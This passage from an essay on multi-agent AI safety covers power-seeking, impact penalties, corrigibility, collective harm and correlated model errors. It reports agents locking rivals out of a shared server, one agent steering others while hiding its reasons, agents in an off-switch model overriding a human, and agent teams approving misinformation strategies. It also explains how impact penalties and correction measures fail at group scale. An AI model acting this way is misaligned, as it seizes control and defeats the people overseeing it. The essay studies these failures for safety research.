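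Locking rivals out of the server is better described as power-seeking as a means, limited to one server. The agent that does this takes away its rivals' ability to use the server because they would otherwise interfere, as instrumental convergence predicts. Carlsmith's conditions also seem to be met on a small scale, since four hours was plenty of time to disable an account and benefit from it.

If lockouts don't count as seeking power, a catastrophe without power-seeking is easier to find, because a million agents could fight over the world's servers and still seek no power. A defender of Turner's conjecture would rightly suspect that such a case was a counterexample only because of the definition. If lockouts do count, an agent with a narrow task may still seek power, and a catastrophe caused by such fights would support the conjecture. Counting lockouts leaves fewer possible counterexamples,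 but any that remain will be more convincing.

The agents that gave up or accepted defeat in the contest sought no power. The Rust agent is harder to judge because the others consented. But it tried to gain control of the shared code by steering their decision while hiding its reasons, which is closer to power-seeking than to ordinary persuasion.

### Power when several agents share a world

The lockouts also reveal a gap in Turner's formula for POWER, which treats everything outside the agent as a fixed environment. On a shared server, what one agent can achieve depends on what the others do. To take account of this, midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extended the definition to several players. These are the screen names of Jacob Stavrianos and Turner. In their model, all the players choose an action at the same moment, and the game ends there. Player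 i's power is

POWER(i, σ) = E[max f(t, a, σ₋ᵢ)]

where:

- σ is the set of strategies that all the players follow, and σ₋ᵢ is the same set without player i's own strategy;
- t is player i's type, which determines its goal;
- a is an action that player i could take, and "max" picks the best one for that type;
- f is the reward that player i can expect from the action;
- E is the average over player i's possible types.

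A player's POWER is how well it could do, on average over its possible goals, if it chose its best action and everyone else kept their current strategies.

Their main result concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number, c, so one player can gain only if others lose. The players' POWER adds up to at least c, because the best each player could do is at least as good as what its actual strategy earns, and those earnings add up to c. The total equals c only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing its own strategy alone.

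For example, suppose Anna and Ben each choose heads or tails. One point goes to Anna if their choices match and to Ben if they differ, so c is 1. If both always choose heads, Anna can win by continuing and Ben can win by switching to tails, so each has a POWER of 1, for a total of 2. If Anna starts choosing at random, Ben's POWER falls to 1/2, but hers is still 1 because Ben still always chooses heads. If Ben also starts choosing at random, Anna's POWER falls to 1/2 as well, and the total is 1.

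Anna reduced Ben's POWER without increasing her own, because the formula for a player's POWER doesn't include that player's strategy. Stavrianos likewise writes in the comments that improving your actions leaves your POWER unchanged but lowers your opponents'. One reader found it strange that players have more POWER in total when they all play badly, since this doesn't make them better off. Turner replied that the result reflects something real, because good players leave others fewer mistakes to exploit.

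The post proposes a wider principle, power-scarcity: when one player gains POWER, another tends to lose it. The theorem supports this only for agents whose goals are completely opposed, and most agents' goals are not. Two farms that draw on the same underground water, for example, can both benefit from restraint, and both lose if the water runs out. When a reader asked whether power-scarcity holds in games that are not constant-sum, Stavrianos answered that they conjectured it did but had proved only limiting cases.

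Agents with identical goals can lack power because they have failed to coordinate. Suppose that two agents each get 2 points if they both use system A, 1 point if they both use system B, and nothing if they use different systems. If both are using B, neither can do better by switching alone, so each has a POWER of 1, although both could have 2. For games like this, in which all players receive the same reward, midco and TurnTrout suspect that every player has as much POWER as it could have. The example shows that this is true only under a further condition.

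A follow-up post, *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, tries to cover the games in between by measuring how well the players' interests fit together. The measure is the highest total reward the players could achieve together minus the sum of each player's highest possible reward. It is 0 when all players receive the same reward. In the post's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, the best total is 4 and the individual maximums add up to 6, so the measure is −2. The post leaves open how this measure relates to power-scarcity, and it leaves games with many moves for later work.

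Edouard Harris simulated agents moving repeatedly around a shared grid with a complicated layout, and found that instrumental convergence became stronger when he forbade them to occupy the same square. This fits the idea that crowding creates competition, but squares on a grid are very different from water rights or bank accounts.

### A working definition

Multi-agent POWER is a poor test of what an agent seeks. If a rival breaks down, an agent's POWER can rise without its doing anything, and an agent that simply gets better at its work can reduce everyone else's. A working definition should therefore depend on the agent's reasons:

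An agent seeks no power in a given situation if none of its actions there are meant to gain or keep abilities its task does not need, or control over people or other agents beyond what its job includes.

An agent that seeks no power does not pursue it as a means or as an end. It may already have a great deal of power, gain more as a side effect, and use whatever access and resources its task requires, but it must not resist when people with the authority to do so stop it or take back its access and resources. Having technical permission to do something does not make it part of the agent's task. Anthropic's agents had the administrative rights to disable one another's accounts, but nobody had asked them to decide who else could use the server.

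The words "in a given situation" matter because a copy of Mythos 5 with the server to itself would have had no rival to lock out. A group of agents can appear to seek no power until their tasks conflict, so a proposed counterexample to the conjecture has to specify what the agents do when that happens.

The assistants in Case A meet the definition if they shut down software only because they think it is dangerous and shutting down dangerous software is part of their job. The cloud firms' agents in Case B also meet it, because they lock out newcomers they mistake for attackers, and keeping attackers out is their job. They would fail it if they locked out newcomers to weaken a competitor. The purchasing agents in Case C meet it as long as they buy water for their clients to use, but would stop meeting it if they began buying water to keep it from one another as the supply ran low.

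## Why limits on each agent do not limit the group

Suppose a developer tests an agent, finds that it seeks no power and does almost no harm, and sells a hundred thousand copies. To conclude from the test that the whole population is safe, the developer must assume that harmlessness carries over from each agent to the group. Philosophers debated that assumption long before anyone could build such agents.

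### The harmless torturers

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) gives the best-known case. In the "Bad Old Days", each of a thousand torturers inflicted severe pain on one victim. Now each torturer presses a button that slightly raises the current for all thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. If an act is wrong only when it makes things worse, it is hard to say what any torturer did wrong.

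Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, replies that some of the steps must make a difference. He imagines asking a victim after each step whether he is in pain. The victim says no when there is no current. If no step felt different from the one before, he would still say no at full current. But at full current he is in agony, so at least one step must feel different.

Nobody knows which step that is, so each torturer has to allow for the chance that it is his. Kagan gives the example of a butcher who orders 25 more chickens each time he has sold 25. Each customer has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so on average each purchase causes one more chicken to suffer, just as if the butcher ordered a new chicken after every sale.

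Julia Nefsky answered Kagan the same year in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm*. She argued that "in pain", like "bald", has no sharp boundary, so a victim might change his answer between two settings that feel the same to him. The harm could then build up without any single step causing it. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a blog post on her paper, defends Kagan's side, arguing that either many contributions each do a little harm or a few do a lot, and the expected harm is much the same either way.

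One can also object that, even if there are triggers, the arithmetic does not always work. Budolfson (2018) argues against the appeal to expected consequences in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*. As *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) explains his argument, supply chains contain buffers, and someone who knows about them can be confident of being far from any trigger. That person's chance of making a difference may be much smaller than we would estimate from the average.

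### A hundred thousand agents and one grid

Electricity grids have buffers too. Suppose a grid has 1,000 megawatts (MW) of reserve, and 100,000 AI agents each manage a piece of equipment that draws 20 kilowatts (kW). One agent uses a fifty-thousandth of the reserve when it switches its equipment on. If all of them switch on their equipment in the same minute, perhaps because they read the same price forecast, they need 2,000 MW, and the grid fails.

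How much difference one agent makes depends on how many others have switched on:

| Other agents switched on | Load without this agent | Load with this agent | What this agent changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 60 MW | 60.02 MW | Almost nothing |
| 50,000 | 1,000 MW | 1,000.02 MW | It causes the blackout |
| 99,999 | 1,999.98 MW | 2,000 MW | Nothing, because the grid fails anyway |

An agent makes a large difference only if exactly 50,000 others have switched on. Kagan makes the same point with the example of a butcher. If 67 people buy chickens, the butcher orders two crates, but he would have ordered two for 66 buyers as well, so no single purchase made a difference.

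An agent that knew nothing about the others might assume that any number of them, from 0 to 99,999, is equally likely to switch on. If a blackout costs $1 billion, the agent's expected share of the damage is $10,000, far more than it could gain by running its equipment for a while, so by Kagan's reasoning it should wait. But an agent with a year of records knows that about 3,000 others usually switch on in any given minute. It concludes, as Budolfson's informed shopper would, that the total is far below the limit, and this is true until the day all the agents switch on together.

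Each agent can therefore reason well about its own effect and still take part in a blackout. An agent that expects few others to switch on sees no danger, and one that correctly predicts the blackout sees that it cannot prevent it alone.

### A penalty for making a difference

Some AI researchers have tried to build restraint into an agent's goal. Turner's proposal for agents that achieve their goals without gaining power grew out of attainable utility preservation, a method that Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, designed for agents whose reward function contains a mistake. Their example is a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment. Its designers can correct the reward function afterwards, but the equipment stays broken. The method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward whenever an action changes what the agent could achieve:

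R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ / scale) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

where:

- R(s, a) is the reward for doing the task, when the agent takes action a in state s;
- Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could achieve some other goal, number i, if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible;
- "no-op" is the action of doing nothing, so each difference between the two Q values is the change that the action makes to one attainable utility;
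- Σ adds up these changes over all the extra goals, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss;
- the scale is usually the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, no-op), which turns the total into a proportion of what the agent could achieve by doing nothing first;
- λ (lambda) sets how strict the penalty is.

The formula penalises gains as well as losses because an agent that escapes shutdown becomes better able to achieve most goals. Without a penalty for gains, the agent would have no reason to accept correction.

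The designers don't have to know which goals matter. Turner and colleagues tested the method in small simulated worlds, where an agent had to reach a target without side effects such as pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a person. They generated the extra goals at random, and in these worlds as few as five were enough to discourage side effects. The simplest version failed one test, in which the agent could disable its off-switch, because it compared acting with waiting for only a single step and the shutdown came later.

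Suppose the agents on the grid have this penalty, and each has three extra goals: cooling a warehouse, charging some vans and pumping water. If an agent does nothing, it can achieve a value of 100 on each goal, so the scale is 300. Switching on its equipment uses a fifty-thousandth of the reserve. If this lowers each value by the same proportion, each falls by 0.002. With λ at 0.67, the researchers' default, the penalty is 0.67 × 0.006 / 300, or about 0.000013. If the task is worth 0.5, the agent switches on its equipment.

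A blackout might lower each value from 100 to 10. An agent that could cause the blackout alone would face a penalty of 0.67 × 270 / 300, or about 0.6, so it would leave its equipment off. The method would stop one agent from causing a blackout but would let 100,000 agents cause one together.

Better forecasting does not help. The penalty compares acting with waiting, and an agent that foresees the blackout expects the grid to fail either way, so its penalty is close to zero. Uncertainty does not restrain the agent either, because a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing the blackout adds only about 0.000006 to the penalty. Kagan's reasoning led to a much more cautious answer because it multiplied the small chance by the harm to everybody. The penalty counts only what the agent itself could achieve, and is at most λ for an agent that loses all of that.

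Turner and colleagues also considered comparing the world after an action with the world at the start, which would register the whole blackout. But this penalises an agent for everything that changes, including the position of a clock's hands. On the grid, it would penalise an agent for the blackout whether or not the agent had switched on its own equipment. The agent would therefore have no extra reason to leave that equipment off, though it might have a reason to interfere with everyone else's. Turner and colleagues chose to compare each action with inaction at that moment partly to allow for the responses of others, such as humans.

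*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method that adjusts λ while the agent works, instead of fixing it in advance, and guarantees a limit on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. This is an improvement for frequent, separate mistakes. The guarantee is less reassuring for a blackout, because a system can have a very low rate of bad outcomes for years and then produce most of them in one minute.

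### Several low-impact AIs

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017), an earlier proposal for restraint, does mention the problem of many agents. It gives an AI the goal u − μR, where u is success at its task, R measures its impact on the world, and μ sets how much impact matters. To measure impact, it compares the world where the AI is turned on with the world where it never starts. One version compares millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI that took over the world would change many of these facts, while one that filtered a few emails would change hardly any.

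At the end, the paper acknowledges that several such AIs might have a large impact together even if none does alone. It suggests making each AI indifferent to the existence or outputs of the others, but calls this a patch for one issue and not a proof that there are no other issues.

The patch would not protect the grid, and an example from the same paper shows why. People want to deflect an approaching asteroid with a laser. A single low-impact AI would refuse to help, since saving the Earth would have a large impact. So the designers build two, Alice and Bob. Alice calculates one coordinate for the laser and considers only worlds where Bob is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so her answer has little impact. Bob does the same with the other coordinate, and with both coordinates the laser hits the asteroid.

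Armstrong and Levinstein present this as a way to get a large benefit from cautious systems, but the method doesn't require the joint effect to be good. If each agent on the grid considers only worlds in which the other agents are off, each will find that 20 kW does no harm. Indifference may stop AIs from deliberately relying on one another to get around their limits, but it doesn't stop their effects from adding up.

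### Dividing the blame

To restrain agents whose effects add up, a designer has to trace the joint effect back to what each agent did. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), a survey by Sandhya Saisubramanian, Shlomo Zilberstein and a colleague, observed that existing work had studied the side effects of a single agent. With several agents, people may be able to report only that the combined result was bad, and the designer must then work out whose actions produced it. The survey also described an opportunity in having several agents, because one may be able to reverse another's side effects.

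Saisubramanian later worked on this problem in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024). The method divides the penalty for a joint side effect into a penalty for each agent. Each agent can then revise its plan separately to reduce its own penalty.

On the grid, dividing the $1 billion equally would charge each agent $10,000, giving each a strong reason to wait. Kagan rejects this kind of division as a moral theory because a person's share of a result may have nothing to do with the difference that person made. Suppose five people save 25 lives, but four of them would have been enough. Each gets credit for five lives, so the fifth person seems justified in joining in even if he could have saved somebody else instead.

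His objection matters less to an engineer, who needs charges that lead to good behaviour and can accept some unfairness. It still matters a little, because a hospital's agent might leave a vital pump off to avoid its share of the blame for a blackout it cannot prevent. Somebody also has to observe the joint effect, set the charge for it and know which agents took part. The agents' own limits provide none of this.

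### Agents that stop accepting correction

If restraint fails, people can try to switch the agents off. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) gives one argument for expecting this, using a simple model of an agent that is unsure what a person wants. If the person knows better, the agent benefits from waiting for approval, because the person will stop it only when its plan is harmful.

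In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) asked whether this holds for more than one agent. In the main part of their model, two agents answer to one human. Each can act immediately, wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off. They choose at the same time and cannot communicate. Everyone receives the same payoff, but the agents may have different beliefs about what it will be. The human knows the true payoffs and usually, but not always, picks the better option.

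An exact limit can be derived for a single agent. Suppose the agent expects its action to be worth μ on average, its uncertainty follows a bell curve with variance σ², and β measures how error-prone the human is. The agent is corrigible if the absolute value of μ is at most σ²/2β. It is therefore more willing to wait for the human when it is less certain of the action's value or trusts the human more.

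Their example is a firm with two advertising campaigns, each controlled by one agent. Both agents believe that their own campaign is worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with σ² and β equal to 1. The limit is 0.5, so each agent would wait if it were alone. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is worth 0.4 times the first campaign plus 0.6 times the second. The first agent's expected payoffs are as follows:

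| First agent's choice | If the second agent switches off | If the second agent launches |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0.48 | −0.10 |
| Wait for the human | 0.49 | −0.18 |
| Switch off | 0 | −0.48 |

Once the second agent launches, the first does better to launch too. If the first waited, the human might run only the other campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. The formula now depends on how much the first agent's launch would add to a campaign that is already running. This averages 0.384, with a variance of 0.32, so the limit falls to 0.16 and the agent no longer waits. The second agent reasons in the same way, and the only stable outcome is that both override the human.

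Agrawal and colleagues also prove that individually corrigible agents remain corrigible as a group if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. This holds for any number of agents. The guarantee fails for other ways of combining values, and they report finding failures in many of them. The grid does not meet the additive condition, because 100,000 actions that are harmless separately cause a blackout together.

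In the example, the lone agent prefers waiting by only about 0.01. The result also depends on doubts about the human, because waiting is always at least as good as any other choice when the human is perfectly rational and the payoffs are certain. The earlier paper *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) works out which beliefs would keep a defending agent corrigible against an adversary, so suitable beliefs can preserve corrigibility in some games. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that communication, or letting agents take turns, could make the problem better or worse.

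The two advertising agents would not be a counterexample to Turner's conjecture. Unlike the agents on the grid, which override nobody, they override a person with the authority to stop them. They therefore no longer count as agents that seek no power, though each would have on its own.

### Teams that lose sight of the whole

The grid and the off-switch model are both idealised. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested teams of language-model agents on twelve tasks where behaving worse could produce a better business result. In ten, a simulated consultancy advised a client on a problem, such as raising a bank's profits, taken from a real case in which American regulators had punished a company. In the other two, a software team built either a system to recommend news articles, where false stories drew more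 views, or one to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treatment cost eight times as much as discharge.

The researchers gave the same tasks to a single agent running on the same model. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on the business goals, on average, and worse on ethics. For the consultancy, "ethics" meant following the principles Anthropic publishes for its models, and the single agent scored 2.92 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of the gap arose because the single agent refused to take part more often, but 2.27 points remained when the researchers removed all refusals. Human raters, who did not know which proposals came from teams, also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

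Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and found two main reasons. First, dividing the work narrowed what each agent thought about. An agent responsible only for financial projections did not consider whether the plan was fair, while a single agent doing all the work saw the whole plan. Second, the agents who did object had little influence. Others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent asked a colleague to approve a strategy that maximised misinformation. The colleague had written a more balanced program, but approved the strategy without comment.

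This harm arises differently from the blackout. The model showed concern for ethics when working alone, but that concern got lost when a team divided the work. The harm was not simply the sum of the agents' actions, and it did not depend on enormous numbers of agents, since teams had between 3 and 16 members in the consultancy tests that varied their size. None of these failures required an agent to seek power.

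The finding does not hold for every model. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 on the consultancy tasks and from 0.154 to 0.007 on the sepsis task, but it did not shrink on the news task. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, showed no general gap, though GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone. Better training of the individual model can therefore greatly reduce the gap, but a developer has to test the team to find out whether it has.

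### Putting the limit on the group

Since the danger comes from the total effect of the agents, one could limit that total instead. For the grid, this would mean replacing the single agent's action in Turner's penalty with the actions of all the agents, and comparing the result with a world in which none of them acts. The penalty for the blackout would then be about 0.6 instead of 0.000013. This is mathematically possible, but it requires three things that a limit on one agent does not.

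The agents need to measure their effects from a shared baseline, such as the load on the grid with all their equipment off. If each agent instead compares its action with its own inaction and takes the behaviour of the other 99,999 as given, no agent's calculation includes the blackout. A shared baseline is harder to agree on when the agents belong to rival firms, because each firm would like its own demand to count as normal and the others' as the problem.

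Somebody also has to count the agents, because a cap that is safe today may be unsafe a month later if firms deploy more of them. With 100,000 agents, a cap of 10 kW each would keep the load within the reserve. If firms then deployed another 100,000 under the same cap, the load would return to 2,000 MW even though every agent had obeyed its limit.

Someone also has to see the total in time to act on it. A grid operator can measure the load, but if 100,000 agents switch on in the same minute, the measurement may come too late. It would be safer to make agents request power before using it, so that the operator could refuse any request that would exceed the reserve. This would also keep the grid in the range where one agent's use doesn't affect another's, which is close to the condition under which Agrawal and colleagues found that corrigibility carries over to the group. They suggest designing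 systems so that the combined effect of the agents is roughly the sum of their individual effects, or rewarding agents in a way that accounts for the harm they do to others.

The agents must also accept the refusal, and someone must have the authority to impose it on agents with thousands of different owners. Kagan notes a similar difficulty with moral duties, since even if a group has a duty to act differently, it is unclear what any one member should do. An operator can address this by giving each agent a definite allowance.

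Electricity is an easier case because there is one quantity to limit and an operator whose job is to measure it. For misleading news, or for decisions about loans and medical care, there may be no way to measure the total and no agreed maximum. Having agents check one another's work is not enough either. Shen and colleagues report that simple forms of review did not close the gap they found. Their reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own.

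## Many agents making the same mistake

All 100,000 agents on the grid could switch on together without anybody organising it or any agent seeking power. The cause would be correlated errors, which many agents make together because they share a model, data, instructions or a situation.

### Where shared errors come from

The million office assistants in Case A are copies of one model. If one copy misreads the security notice, most of the others probably will too, because they apply the same program to the same words. Some may still read it correctly, since a language model's output is usually partly random.

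Different models can share errors because their developers train them on much of the same text. A false belief that is common on the internet can end up in all of them. If a firm gives every agent the same ambiguous rule, agents that run on different models may also misread it in the same way.

Agents might also make the same mistake because they work in the same place. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, gives the examples of a company's main code repository and a very common website. If some feature of such a place triggers misaligned behaviour, it could do so in every agent that works there, even if the agents never communicate. Anderson reports no case of this, which he distinguishes from bad behaviour that passes from one agent to another.

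### What correlation does to ten thousand agents

Suppose that n agents face the same situation, that each errs with probability p, and that the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ (rho). A correlation of 0 means that one agent's error tells us nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always err together. The variance of the share of agents that fail, which measures how far that share strays from its average, is

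Var(failing share) = p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

This can be derived by counting each error as 1 and each success as 0. Each agent then contributes a variance of p(1 − p), and each ordered pair of agents contributes a covariance of ρp(1 − p). Summing over the n agents and n(n − 1) pairs gives the variance of the number of errors, and dividing by n² gives the variance of the share.

For independent agents the variance would be p(1 − p)/n. A correlated group therefore varies as much as a smaller group of independent agents, whose size is

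effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This number never exceeds 1/ρ when ρ is above 0, however many agents we add. The results below are for 10,000 agents that each err 1% of the time. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

| Correlation ρ | Average number of failures | Standard deviation of the failing share | Effective number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.1 percentage points | 10,000 |
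| 0.01 | 100 | 1.0 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 3.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 7.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 100 | 9.9 | 1 |

If the mistakes of 10,000 agents have a pairwise correlation of only 0.1, the share of agents making a mistake varies as much as it would among about ten independent agents. The correlation doesn't change the average number of mistakes, but it makes days with far more or far fewer mistakes than average more likely.

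Suppose that on one day in a thousand something makes all 10,000 agents fail, and that on every other day each agent has an independent 0.9% chance of failing. The average is still about 100 failures a day, and the correlation is about 0.1. But someone who watched the agents for a year would most likely see around 90 failures every day and think them slightly more reliable than they are. A payment service that can cope with 500 failures a day would practically never go down if the agents failed independently, but with the shared trigger it goes down about once every three years.

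*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives a more gradual account of shared errors. Each model has a hidden score, √r × U + √(1 − r) × ξ, where U is luck that all the models share, ξ is the model's own luck, and r sets how much the shared luck matters. A model errs when its score crosses a threshold. If r is 0.5 and the error rate is 1%, the correlation between errors is only about 0.12. Even with this low correlation, about once in 740 occasions the shared luck is so bad that at least 39% of a large population fails.

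### When sharing an algorithm lowers the average

The average stays the same in the formula because each agent's error rate is fixed. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can also lower the average when decision-makers compete. "Algorithmic monoculture" means many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if everyone plants the same crop.

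In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same candidates. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, each taking the highest remaining candidate on its list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm takes the algorithm's second choice, and a good candidate whom the algorithm wrongly ranked third gets no job. If the second firm used its own ranking instead, it might hire that candidate.

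Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that two competing firms can each do best by using the same hiring algorithm, whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people if neither used it. This happens for some level of accuracy if two conditions hold. The first is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. The second is that a firm does better when its rival chooses less accurately.

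The losses in these examples are mostly small. In one, the loss is about 4%. In another, with three firms, each firm gets a value of 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under one standard model of ranking, sharing the algorithm makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

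*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical reply, considers the common objections that monoculture shuts some people out everywhere, affects their agency and invites gaming, and makes poor use of information. It argues that some of these objections fail and that the others are not decisive. It also warns against a quick analogy with crops. Its arguments are good ones about hiring and lending, but they are less reassuring about payments or electricity, where the damage depends on how many agents fail at once.

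### How alike copies of one model are

Anthropic looked for conformity in the same series of experiments as the fight over the server. In one, 30 agents running on the same model started building a computer game at the same time. Each had to name its branch, a separate line of work on the code, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked another group to make something impressive, over half the agents built one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

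Choosing the same name does little harm in itself, but it is striking because the agents could have chosen almost anything. Conformity did more harm in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Although the agents could talk to one another, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic does not give the number of games or compare the agents with human players. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) compares language models with people in coordination games and reports that the models' choices were much more alike, even when the players had no reason to agree.

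These experiments measure similar behaviour, which is not always a shared error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures errors directly, using questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. On four data sets, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.91, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for two different models. At a correlation of 0.9, the average of a million copies' estimates is hardly more accurate than one copy's estimate. The models were small, and larger ones may behave differently.

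### How alike different models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of different models. It uses two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models in the 349-model collection both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the 71-model collection, the figures were 60% and 33%.

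When more accurate models were wrong, they more often gave the same wrong answer, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for which developer had made each model. Models may be becoming more alike as they improve. But some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, and more accurate models may choose those more often.

They also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each ranked the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had ranked people at random, almost everyone would have received an interview somewhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants received none, though some of them may have been unsuitable. When all firms used the same model, the applicants who got jobs tended to get ones they liked better, because several firms wanted them.

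Local knowledge may be a particular weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%.

The ρ in the formula depends on how often models are wrong on the same question, whether or not they give the same wrong answer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured ρ for nine models from seven makers. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. All nine were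 wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, where Kohli would have expected fewer than one if their errors had been independent.

Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, so some of these errors are debatable. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was 2.7. He estimated that panels of people would score between 4.0 and 5.8. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models were worth about 1.6 independent ones in a test on software packages.

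Models' forecasts look even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the predictions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and reports an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

All of these figures would need adjusting before they could be used in the table above. Kohli's models were wrong about a third of the time, and correlation can be much lower for rare errors, as the hidden-score example shows. The studies give good reason to doubt that different models err independently, but they don't show how often thousands of agents would make the same rare and serious mistake.

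### When every agent reads the same false news

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in a single asset whose true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders were copies of one language model, and the rest bought and sold at random. The more traders ran on the model, the closer the price stayed to the true value. All the copies received fairly accurate information about that value, so their agreement moved the price toward it.

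The researchers then showed every copy eight comments each round, all claiming that this information overstated the value by 25–30%. When all the traders ran on the model, the gap between price and true value was now five to seven times as large as when they all traded at random. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time.

This was a harsh test, because the comments told the traders to use the lower value and only the original information contradicted the comments. It shows how much damage one bad source can do if everyone trusts it, but not how often that happens. The market was also very simple, and the researchers ran each setting only three times.

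### The CrowdStrike outage

Copies of the same software have already failed together on a large scale. On 19 July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike released an update that crashed Windows computers running its software. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The impact was still broad because many critical services used CrowdStrike. Insurance Journal (2024) reported grounded flights, broadcasters off air and customers without access to healthcare or banking.

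The faulty update was a settings file, not an AI agent. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), it made the software check a 21st input when the software had received only 20. The mismatch had existed since February. CrowdStrike's tests missed it because they allowed any value for the 21st input, so the software never tried to read that input. Four earlier files worked for the same reason. A checking program then approved the new file because the program was written as if all 21 inputs would be present.

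The outage followed the shared-trigger pattern, in which everything works for months and then millions of machines fail on the same day. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). This protected computers that came online later but did not repair those that had already crashed. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* called the recommended fix "almost too simple", but organisations that couldn't automate it had to apply it to each computer by hand.

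CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that by 24 July, the number of Windows machines connected to its service was back to more than 97% of its level before the update. By 29 July, nearly eleven days after the crash, it was back to about 99%. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was essentially complete.

### Would more variety help?

Mac and Linux computers running CrowdStrike's software were unaffected, so variety in operating systems limited the damage. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to behave less uniformly than those in its experiments, because they will have different backgrounds and will presumably not all run on its models. But it still expects agents that face the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

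The evidence suggests that using models from different makers prevents fewer shared mistakes than one might hope. Kim and colleagues found that coming from the same company raised models' agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points in their larger set of models and about 2 in their smaller set. Kohli found correlations of about 0.44 within a company and 0.39 between companies, and his three most similar pairs each combined models from different makers. Ross and colleagues found no significant effect of a shared maker on how similarly models traded, though they compared only seven models.

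Suppose 10,000 agents run on ten models in equal numbers, and errors by copies of the same model have a correlation of 0.9. If different models erred independently, the agents would be equivalent to about 11 independent agents. If the correlation between models is 0.6, near the top of the range for numerical estimates, they are equivalent to only about 1.6. Using ten models is still better than using one, but the correlation between them removes most of the protection.

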